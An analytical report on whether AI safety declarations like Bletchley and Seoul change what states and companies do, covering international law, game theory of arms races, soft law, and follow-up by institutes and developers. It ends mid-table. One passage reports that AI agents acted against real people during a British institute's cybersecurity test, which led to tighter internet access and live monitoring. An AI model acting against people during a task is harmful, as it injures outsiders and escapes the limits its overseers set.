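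That duty is one of due diligence, so a state must take all reasonable steps but need not succeed. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that the standard becomes more demanding as the harm becomes more likely and more serious. The duty applies before harm occurs, and it includes assessing risks and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states. Governments must also supervise companies, since the duty covers "regulating the activities of private actors", according to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*.

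Suppose criminals use an American company's model to shut down hospitals in Kenya, and Kenya claims that the United States failed to supervise the company. The United States could not easily argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because in 2023 it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm in a paragraph that singles out cybersecurity.

It would still have a defence. An American lawyer would certainly quote the admission in the same paragraph that these models are poorly understood and therefore "hard to predict". The best reply is that due diligence includes risk assessment, so a government that admits it does not understand a danger has more reason to investigate it.

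A general warning is also weaker evidence than a specific one. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2004, an expert report had warned the authorities that methane could explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. They did nothing effective, and two years later an explosion there killed 39 people. The report had identified the place and the hazard, while the Bletchley governments warned about a whole technology.

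Besides proving knowledge, Kenya would have to show that the United States had reasonable measures available and did not take them, and the declaration specifies hardly any. The thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul could have helped Kenya show this, because the Court expects a diligent state to take account of international standards.

The declaration also matters less than it did in 2023 as evidence that a state knew of the risks. After the break-ins of summer 2026, claiming ignorance would be almost as hard for a state that never endorsed any declaration as for one that did.

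### Does the law already require states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, whatever they have or have not signed. The three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many experts think that AI could cause human extinction, although they do not agree on how likely it is.
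2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law, which applies beyond the environment.
3. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, including those that private companies create.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development now, without waiting for proof.

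They leave the form of regulation open, but the human rights cases they cite on dangerous activities refer to licensing, security and supervision.

The first premise is fairly easy to accept. The evidence cited for it is a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm might be more persuasive in court than the survey because governments wrote it, though it does not mention extinction.

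The second premise is the weakest, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers dispute it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as customary law. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend towards" making it part of customary law. Some scholars confine the principle to the environment. When the International Court of Justice discussed precaution in 2025, it quoted the Rio declaration and noted that the climate treaties call for precautionary measures. It did not declare the principle customary, although it had just declared the duty to cooperate customary.

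However, the judges listed precautionary measures, "if necessary", among the things due diligence can require. This probably gives the argument a safer basis than a free-standing principle would. It does not support the more ambitious idea in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that developers should have to prove their products safe before selling them. In 2010 the Court refused to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, and Druzin and colleagues concede that a reading that reverses it lacks enough international support.

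The third premise has better authority behind it, but mostly for dangers that people already understand. In a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to life. The UN Human Rights Committee has since gone further and asked states to address "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues point out that in 2022 it considered a complaint from Torres Strait Islanders about sea levels 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence, although that argument gets weaker as the technology advances.

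State behaviour also counts against the conclusion that the law already obliges states to regulate existential risk from AI. In 2024 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, together with several other countries, adopted a binding treaty on AI. The treaty does not specifically address existential risk, and it would be strange to leave this out if they thought they already had a duty to regulate it.

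The Court's formula combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Since nothing is worse than extinction, even a small risk of it might oblige governments to do a great deal. But the same reasoning would apply to any imaginable disaster, so courts need some minimum of evidence. For climate change, the Court had decades of scientific assessments and called the risk "indisputably established", which nobody can say of extinction from AI. Critics of regulation also argue that its costs are certain while the danger is not. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

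A state that wants compensation has to show a "causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its injury, as China Daily reported of the climate opinion. That could be very hard if a company in one country publishes a model, somebody in a second country removes its safeguards and criminals in a third use it. *Word Made Law* suggests that even if the Court had found a duty in the nuclear tests cases, it might not have found convincing evidence of injury caused by France's tests alone. After extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. But a state can breach a duty of due diligence before any harm occurs, so causation is more of an obstacle to compensation than to the duty itself.

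States owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, so even a state that has suffered no damage may complain of a breach. If a similar duty covered AI, any country could accuse the United States or China of failing to regulate its companies. But the accusing country would need a court with jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, and China has no such consent in place.

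Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights bodies, which already hear complaints from individuals. This approach might work against Britain or France in the European Court of Human Rights, but it would not work against the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. Neither country allows individuals to bring complaints against it to the UN Human Rights Committee.

The General Assembly could get around this by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change in March 2023. No single government can veto such a request. The judges would then have to decide how much knowledge of the risk 28 governments had acknowledged by using the word "catastrophic".

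## How could a promise that nobody can enforce change what states do?

Courts rarely hold governments to political commitments, so a declaration has to work mainly by changing what governments expect of one another or what they want. Economists study a simplified version of this problem as "cheap talk", which Farrell and Rabin define in *Cheap Talk* (1996) as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". They reject both the view that such messages are worthless because anybody can lie and the view that talking reliably leads people to the best outcome.

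Whether a promise that nobody can enforce is believable depends on whether the speaker would gain from lying. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If a weak applicant would be miserable in a demanding job, Sally has no reason to exaggerate and the employer can believe her. If everybody wants the demanding job because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from what she says. A government that says it is worried about AI could be in either position.

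### Two states in a race

Suppose two states are developing frontier AI. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain its developers or let them race. The numbers are each state's payoffs, with State A's first, and higher is better.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **State A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, but each does worst if it restrains alone. Let p be the probability State A assigns to State B restraining.

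- If State A restrains, it expects 4p.
- If State A races, it expects 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p.

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. If each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will restrain itself, both race and get 2. If they then issue a joint statement, and each believes it enough to raise its estimate to 70%, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. Both then restrain and get 4, without any threats or payments.

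Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch rabbits alone.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing against a restrained rival. If that payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p however large p is. Racing gets a state 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that believes its rival's promise to hold back does better by taking advantage of it. Both states race and get 2, and a statement of intentions doesn't help unless it also changes the payoffs.

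Between these cases, the more a state gains by racing while its rival holds back, the surer it must be that the rival will hold back before it does so itself. If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 3.5, the state needs to be 80% sure.

### What decides which game it is

The value of a lead probably matters most. According to *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), states that see a large advantage in striking first are more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt. In AI, a lead that a rival can copy within months has modest value, but one that brings lasting military superiority is extremely valuable.

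The payoffs also depend on who would suffer if things went wrong. A state that races alone may lose control of its own system, and its rival's restraint would not save it. Leaders who take that risk seriously should put the payoff for racing well below 5, perhaps below 4. Leaders who mainly fear a rival's weapons will see racing as protection. Two governments can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about which game they are playing.

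Quick detection also discourages cheating. If the rival notices within weeks and starts racing too, the cheat gets 5 only briefly, and then both get 2. Rival companies can keep prices high in a similar way, because each expects the other to end the arrangement after the first breach. The threat of retaliation works only if the contest has many rounds, so it would not deter a state that could win the race outright before its rival reacted.

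AI systems that build better AI systems, a prospect that worried the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026, could make racing either more or less tempting. They could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, but they could also make the winner much more likely to lose control.

The two states need not face the same payoffs. If State A gets 5 for racing alone and State B gets only 3, State A always races. State B knows this and races too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint. Leaders act on what they believe the payoffs are. When the American treasury secretary calls a technological lead the best defence, he seems to think his country's payoff for racing alone is 5.

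A statement about danger may be useful in a way that a promise is not. A government that says AI could cause a catastrophe by accident is telling its rivals something about how it sees its own payoffs. If they believe it, they have some reason to think they are in a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to do so.

### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk should achieve nothing even in the stag hunt. A state that secretly plans to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to hold back and has good reason to promise to do the same. A sincere state would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it.

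Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, meaning and games*, quote Aumann's illustration. Alice, a cautious player, has agreed with Bob to cooperate. Just before she acts, she realises that Bob would want her to keep the agreement even if he distrusted her and planned to break it. Bob can reason about her in the same way, so "it is as if there were no agreement", and Alice makes the safe choice she would have made anyway.

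Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties a message can have. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise of restraint is self-committing but not self-signalling in the stag hunt, and it is neither in the prisoner's dilemma.

The same problem affects statements about danger. A government that privately thinks the risk is small may still want its rival to think the risk is large and to slow down.

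Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Farrell had argued in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if a player chooses an action before sending a message, but much less clear if the message comes first. A government that has not yet decided what to do may sign a declaration sincerely, see that its rival expects restraint, and then find that restraint is its best choice.

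### What happened when people played the game

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on students in Barcelona, who played for small sums against anonymous partners. One player in each pair could send a written message about what he or she intended to do. In one version of the stag hunt, with the same two-thirds threshold as the example above, both players cooperated in 84% of rounds with a message and 21% without one.

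In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about 10% of players cooperated. These students readily lied when they could gain from it, so respect for a written promise cannot by itself explain why they cooperated in the stag hunt.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing, in a version of the game with a higher threshold. Both players cooperated in 88% of rounds when the sender wrote the message before choosing. When the sender had to choose first, and the receiver knew it, cooperation fell to 38%. By analogy, a declaration should be more persuasive from a government that is still undecided than from one that has already paid for its data centres.

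An experiment at the University of Manchester gave Aumann's argument more support. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found that letting players talk raised mutual cooperation only from 5.5% to 18.5% in a stag hunt where his argument applies. In a similar game, where a player who made the safe choice had no reason to care what the other did, talking raised it from 2% to 70%.

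Talk also did some harm in the Aumann version. The share of rounds in which only one player cooperated rose from 27% to 47%. In the AI example, the lone cooperator is a state that trusts a declaration, restrains its developers and gets 0.

Charness later ran the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona and got mutual cooperation in 84% of rounds, so the payoffs do not explain the gap. One likely reason for it is that both Manchester players announced their plans at the same time, whereas only one player did in Barcelona. A joint declaration looks more like the Manchester version, although diplomats negotiate for weeks beforehand and the students could not. Neither experiment closely resembles dealings between two governments with intelligence services and a long history of mutual suspicion.

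Another reply is that even a weak preference for honesty can support cooperation. Demichelis and Weibull assume that people prefer honesty only as a tie-breaker, so they lie whenever they gain by it. In their model, when a large population with a common language repeatedly plays a game like the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome. Heller, in *Language, meaning, and games*, objects that the result comes from a discontinuity in the assumed preferences, not from a small aversion to lying as such. The model also fits AI poorly, because two leading powers might run the decisive race only once.

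Baliga and Sjöström give the most relevant reply, because they model an arms race directly. They assume that nearly every government would prefer not to arm if its rival didn't, but that a few would arm whatever their rival did. Slightly nervous governments then arm in case their rival is one of those few. More relaxed governments arm because the nervous ones might, and the fear spreads. Under some conditions a race is certain, even though each side thinks the other is extremely unlikely to be one that would arm regardless.

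Talk can reduce the chance of that race from certain to nearly zero if aggressive governments are rare enough. Aggressive and peaceful governments both send a friendly message, because both want the rival to stay unarmed. But governments in between, which mostly want to match whatever the rival does, do better by sending a hostile message, because that tells them what to expect. A friendly message carries some information because not every government sends it.

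If this is right, a declaration mild enough for every government to sign reveals very little about any of them, and a refusal to sign can be more informative. A government can also sign in order to deceive. In 1935 Hitler's Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, a move that Baliga and Sjöström describe as an insincere friendly strategy.

### Common knowledge that others are worried

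A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Imagine 28 ministers who each fear an AI catastrophe but suspect that the others would laugh at the idea. They could learn from private letters that the others share their fear. A public signing also makes that fear common knowledge, because each minister sees the others sign and knows that they are watching too.

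Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show why the higher levels matter. In their model, two states have slightly inaccurate information about whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Each may be certain that it is a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, but at some higher level a state cannot be sure that its rival is sure that it is sure, and so on. If restraint requires enough confidence in the rival, a state with doubts will race, and so will a state that fears its rival has doubts. The same reasoning applies at each level, so both states race even when each is certain that they are in a stag hunt.

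Acharya and Ramsay find that talk, such as a declaration, often fails to solve this problem. They prove that with the payoffs of the stag hunt above, restraint is impossible if only one state can speak. If each state can send one of two messages, their proof that talk fails covers only cases where the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is almost as high as the payoff from mutual restraint (above about 3.7, rather than the 3 in the stag hunt). They leave open whether richer kinds of talk could work.

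Declarations are also limited because a signing shows everyone only that the others endorsed a statement, not that they believe it. And a government worried about the risk may race harder, to make sure that somebody it trusts builds advanced AI first.

The best evidence for this route would be internal records and memoirs showing that officials revised their view of a rival's fears after a summit and then acted on the new view, perhaps by proposing talks they had previously thought pointless. Leaders repeating the same phrase would be weak evidence, since they can do that without believing one another.

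### A focal point for later talks

A focal point is a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to think of it. In the economist Thomas Schelling's example from 1960, people who have agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to name a place all go to Grand Central Station. Farrell and Rabin point out that people who can talk usually do better, since the most famous meeting place is rarely the most convenient.

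Governments have too many possible definitions, tests and forums to discuss them all again at every summit, so an earlier declaration gives them a starting point. For example, the ministers at Seoul proposed measuring severe risk by what a model could do without safeguards. Officials who start from that definition can go straight to arguing about where to set the threshold.

An unenforceable promise works best when governments care more about having a common standard than about which standard it is. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a favourite, they still haven't agreed where to go. American and Chinese officials would have the same problem if each proposed their own country's safety tests.

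The best sign of a focal point would be a later agreement that uses an earlier text's definition even though some signatories had wanted a different one. A term that disappears as soon as a new host takes over, as severe-risk thresholds did in Paris, was probably a weak focal point.

### A cost to reputation

Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that a state that breaks an international promise can face retaliation, find that other states stop complying too, or lose its reputation for reliability, which makes its next agreement harder to get. They expect these consequences to be milder for a non-binding text than for a treaty, but not absent.

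In the prisoner's dilemma above, even a modest loss of reputation can change which choice is better. Suppose a state that promised restraint, and then raced against a rival that kept its word, loses 2 points of reputation. Its payoff falls from 5 to 3, and the two states are back in the stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice for a state that trusts its rival to show restraint too. If the loss were less than 1, racing would still be the better choice whatever the rival did. With any such loss, the promise is no longer cheap talk in the strict sense, because breaking it lowers the state's payoff.

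How much a state damages its reputation by breaking a promise depends on whether other governments can see the breach and agree that it is one, which a phrase like "as appropriate" makes very difficult. It also depends on whether the state has a good reputation to lose. Lipson (1991) notes in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that a state with a bad reputation risks little by staking it again.

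If concern for reputation leads governments to keep their promises, other endorsers should quote the declaration when they criticise a government for breaking it, and that government should lose something it wanted, such as a place in a testing partnership. A government that takes the trouble to argue that it did comply also shows some concern for its reputation. Silence from the other endorsers suggests that a government loses nothing by breaking its promise.

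### Arguments at home

A declaration can also change policy through domestic pressure, even if no foreign government pays attention to it. An official who wants money for model testing can tell the finance ministry that the prime minister has already acknowledged the danger. A campaigner can ask in public why nothing has followed, as dissidents in the Soviet bloc did with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Such pressure can change what a government wants, so it might help even where states would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma.

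Of the views described in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), this route is closest to that of the "constructivists", scholars who think that states form their interests partly by dealing with one another. Shaffer and Pollack add that groups with little influence in international negotiations can be powerful once an agreement has to be carried out at home. This can help or hurt, because AI companies are domestic groups too, and they can use a phrase like "pro-innovation" as easily as campaigners can use "catastrophic".

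The informality of declarations may weaken this route. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that independent negotiators sometimes prefer informal bodies because these keep them free from domestic control. Legislators who never debated a declaration may feel no duty to fund what it promises.

Bills, budget requests and parliamentary questions that cite the declaration would be some evidence that it changes policy in this way, but not enough, because officials often cite such texts to support decisions they have already made. A better test would compare countries that endorsed the declaration with countries that had similar plans before the summit but did not endorse it.

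### A mandate for new bodies

Governments can use a declaration to assign work to a body such as a scientific panel or a network of institutes. Its staff keep working after the ministers leave, and they have their own reasons to want the work to continue. In the stag hunt, such a body helps most if it can check what developers are doing, because a state then has evidence beyond its rival's word that the rival is restraining its developers.

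A vague text can also become more exact this way. Guzman and Meyer describe how international tribunals and organisations issue non-binding interpretations of binding rules, which still change what governments expect of one another. An AI body could do something similar by publishing a test for dangerous capabilities, which governments might then use to judge each other, although it would be elaborating on a declaration rather than a treaty.

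A new body's name and website are weak evidence that a summit changed what a government does. Convincing evidence would be a budget, access to models that the body could not otherwise have had, survival after a change of government, and a decision that went differently because of the body's findings. It would also help to know whether the government had planned the body before the summit, since it might then have been created anyway.

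### Why states choose soft law

Treaties are already hard to enforce, so Guzman calls it "puzzling" that states would choose to make their promises even less credible. International relations scholars' main explanations differ on what states gain from this choice and on what makes an agreement "soft".

Lipson gives mostly practical reasons why states choose informal agreements. They include speed, flexibility and freedom from ratification, all of which AI declarations plainly offer. He adds that informal agreements let states avoid visible pledges and settle matters quietly, which fits the AI summits less well because the hosts wanted as much publicity as they could get. He also stresses that informal agreements can deal with major issues, since the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis that way.

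*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) treats the softness of an agreement as a matter of degree. Agreements vary in how precise they are, how strongly they bind states, and how much authority they delegate to a third party such as a court. Governments can soften one of these and leave the others hard. The Bletchley Declaration is soft in all three respects.

Shaffer and Pollack note that the legal scholar Kal Raustiala prefers to separate an agreement's form from its substance rather than speak of hard and soft law. The distinction is useful for AI, where campaigners often ask for a binding treaty as if legal force alone determined whether states would change what they do.

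Guzman and Meyer also distinguish legal force from precision, but they still find "soft law" a useful category. They use the term for non-binding rules that help to interpret binding ones, and for promises that create expectations about future conduct. They offer four explanations for soft law. They consider simple coordination, where any agreed focal point will do, the least important. Another explanation is that tribunals and organisations interpret binding rules.

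The most original explanation, the "loss avoidance" theory, is that states may prefer a declaration to a treaty because breaking it does less damage to their reputation. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, but when a state loses reputation, nobody receives anything. Suppose a state loses 1 point of reputation for breaking a declaration and 4 for breaking a treaty, and that the treaty cuts the chance of a breach from 30% to 20%. The expected loss of reputation is then 0.3 points under the declaration and 0.8 under the treaty. The treaty adds 0.5 points of expected loss and prevents 0.1 breaches on average, so it is worth having only if each breach it prevents saves the two states more than 5 points between them.

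Their "delegation" theory is that states that doubt whether today's rule will suit future conditions may want somebody to be able to depart from it and bring the others along without a formal renegotiation. That seems a good reason to avoid fixing technical limits for AI in a treaty. This flexibility also gives the most influence to the states that others have to follow, which in AI are the United States and China.

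Loss avoidance explains why states might leave a serious promise non-binding, but it fits the AI summits less well, because the governments promised so little that they could hardly breach it. A simpler explanation is that they had not yet agreed on anything definite to promise. The theory would apply better to the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, because a government could clearly break it.

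Scholars disagree more deeply about whether states choose soft law together. Guzman and Meyer assume that states try to maximise the joint value of their agreements. Roger allows for states that want different degrees of formality, and the more powerful ones may then get their way. Roger's account seems closer to the AI negotiations, where most governments might accept stronger rules but the states with the leading developers can refuse them. Koremenos (2011) wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested the insights of Lipson or other early writers on informal cooperation, so the neatness of these theories is not a good reason to trust them.

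Most of these writers treat soft law as a substitute for hard law or a step towards it. Shaffer and Pollack add that governments sometimes adopt a new text to undermine an old one, especially when powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs. The American-backed statement on "AI opportunity" of June 2026 may be partly an example of this. A government that dislikes the warnings in one declaration can sponsor another that omits them, then cite whichever it prefers.

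## What did governments and companies do after signing?

Since 2023 governments have published the scientific report they discussed at Bletchley and built institutes that test advanced models. They have not agreed on the severe-risk thresholds that ministers hoped to propose in time for the Paris summit. Most of the big Western AI companies published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul, but four leading ones later weakened their pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous.

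It is harder to say how much of this happened because of a declaration, since some of the work had started before anyone signed.

| Promise | Where made | Result | Under way already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific report on advanced AI | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Interim version in May 2024; full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | No, but Britain had prepared the plan before the summit |
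| State testing of frontier models | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | British and American institutes, both announced by the first day of the summit | Yes, in Britain from April 2023 |
| A network of institutes | Seoul, May 2024 | First meeting in November 2024 | Partly: Britain and the United States were already working together |
| Proposals for severe-risk thresholds | Seoul, May 2024 | No shared thresholds, at Paris or since | No |
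| Company safety frameworks | Seoul, May 2024 | 12 of 20 companies published one | Partly: three companies already had one |

### The scientific report

A week after the Bletchley summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that every country there had welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report, and that Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Governments have kept this promise better than any other. Bengio's team published an interim version shortly before the Seoul summit and the first full edition a few weeks before the Paris summit. About 100 experts contributed to that edition (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). The second edition came out in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

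*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that its writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. Governments nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts but does not endorse any policy.

Twenty-nine countries nominated someone for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, including China and 26 of the other 27 original endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration, as well as Mexico and New Zealand. The exception was the United States, which had supported the first edition. So nearly all the governments that accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023 were still helping to study the danger more than two years later, even though they had stopped mentioning it in their declarations.

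The second edition also contains one of the few visible traces of the declaration's wording. It covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, leaving out topics such as bias and copyright that the first edition had covered. It explains this focus by quoting the declaration's statement that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. A sentence that diplomats negotiated in 2023 helped to define a scientific project in 2026, although the writers might have chosen the same focus anyway, since they had consulted widely and wanted to avoid duplicating a new United Nations panel.

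The report has had less influence on later declarations. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to its second edition that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature", and praised the use of thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Later that month his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose final text did not mention risk.

### From a taskforce to an institute

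Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, but the declaration cannot have caused it. Sunak promised the institute in a speech on 26 October, six days before the declaration came out. The government built the institute around a taskforce on advanced AI that it had set up in April 2023, before Sunak announced a summit. The United States announced its own institute on the first day of the summit, two days after President Biden's executive order on AI. The summit may well have hurried both announcements, because leaders like to have something to announce at such events, but the two governments might have done the same if the delegates had endorsed no text.

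Both institutes have survived a change of government, which a body created only for a summit might not have done, but they now have new names and narrower missions.

In 2023 ministers said that the British institute would study everything from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The institute still researches loss of control, so its work on extreme risk continued after the change of name.

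The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for risks, such as whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but its tasks now include assessing foreign rivals' models and guarding American companies against foreign rules the administration considers burdensome.

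At Bletchley, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The American testing centre signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, but with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The centre may have lost influence a month later, when Trump's executive order on early access to frontier models gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies and only a consultative role to the centre's parent agency. The order does not directly mention testing, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the centre's evaluations would be connected to it.

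The British institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. On 1 October 2026 it reported that it could resume most of its work, having tightened the agents' internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Later that month, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Its position is awkward because it relies on the cooperation of developers, some of whom would be the first targets of a new law.

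The network of institutes is more plausibly a product of the declarations. Leaders proposed it in the annex to the Seoul Declaration, and six months later it held its first meeting, in San Francisco, with nine countries and the European Union as members. China is not a member. All nine countries except Kenya had endorsed the Seoul Declaration. But Britain and the United States had already agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to seek similar partnerships with other countries, so they might have built something like the network without the declaration.

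In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Both institutes that started the network had already dropped the word from their own names.

### What happened to the thresholds?

Governments adopted no severe-risk thresholds at the Paris summit. These would have been the most useful result of the summits, because governments could have used them to decide when a model required action. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a commentary on the Paris summit, called it "a major shift in global AI policy" and noted that the EU, too, had backed away from its strictest proposals.

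Meanwhile, AI models were getting closer to being able to help people make chemical or biological weapons, one of the dangers ministers had named at Seoul. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The ministers had wanted a threshold for just this situation. Without one, each company decided for itself how much uncertainty to accept and which safeguards were enough.

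The US government has since acted on its own judgement of what is too dangerous. In 2026 it directed Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about their hacking abilities. It then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

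These restrictions did more to control the release of a frontier model than anything in the declarations. In practice they resemble a severe-risk threshold, except that one government set it and other countries cannot see where it lies, because Trump's June order classifies the process for deciding which models count as "covered". The declarations are unlikely to have motivated the administration, which had refused to sign the Paris statement and has rejected global governance of AI. The new models' hacking abilities are enough to explain why it acted.

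### What companies signed at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Other countries:** Cohere (Canada), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea) and Zhipu AI (China).

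By 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), four more companies had joined: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. Each would publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit in February 2025. The promise to stop is stronger than anything governments have said about their own conduct, though each company sets its own thresholds.

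Soon after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published framework, although xAI's was only a draft. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on phones and other devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) later counted eight of twenty companies as having failed to keep the promise, presumably by adding IBM and Samsung to the six.

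Some of the twelve would have had a framework without Seoul. Companies began publishing such frameworks in September 2023, before either summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic was first, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the companies signed in Seoul.

The other nine wrote their first frameworks after that, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the last week or so before the deadline. This timing is good evidence that the pledge changed what companies did, or at least when they did it. It is not conclusive, because the EU was drafting rules that would soon require much the same document. The companies had also made their own promise with a deadline, whereas governments had set themselves only an "ambition".

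In December 2025, all six companies that missed the deadline were still on METR's list of those that had not published a framework. A July 2026 review found that Mistral still needed to publish a full framework and that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had none.

In China, signing seems to have made no difference to whether companies published a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so by late 2025, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which never signed.

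### Scoring the companies

Researchers have graded companies on their voluntary promises in several ways, with very different results.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen original signatories against every part of the pledge just after the deadline. Ten fell short, including Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks. Six got an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The group found all the companies' risk thresholds vague.

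*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores sixteen companies on eight earlier commitments, which they made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. The scores are based on a detailed rubric and on what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was about half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of them may have better security than they disclose, but the pledges included no system for monitoring compliance, so outsiders could judge only what companies published.

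The most detailed study of the Seoul frameworks is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work for SaferAI, a research group that also helped to write G42's framework. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. The overall results were low:

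| Company | Score | Company | Score |
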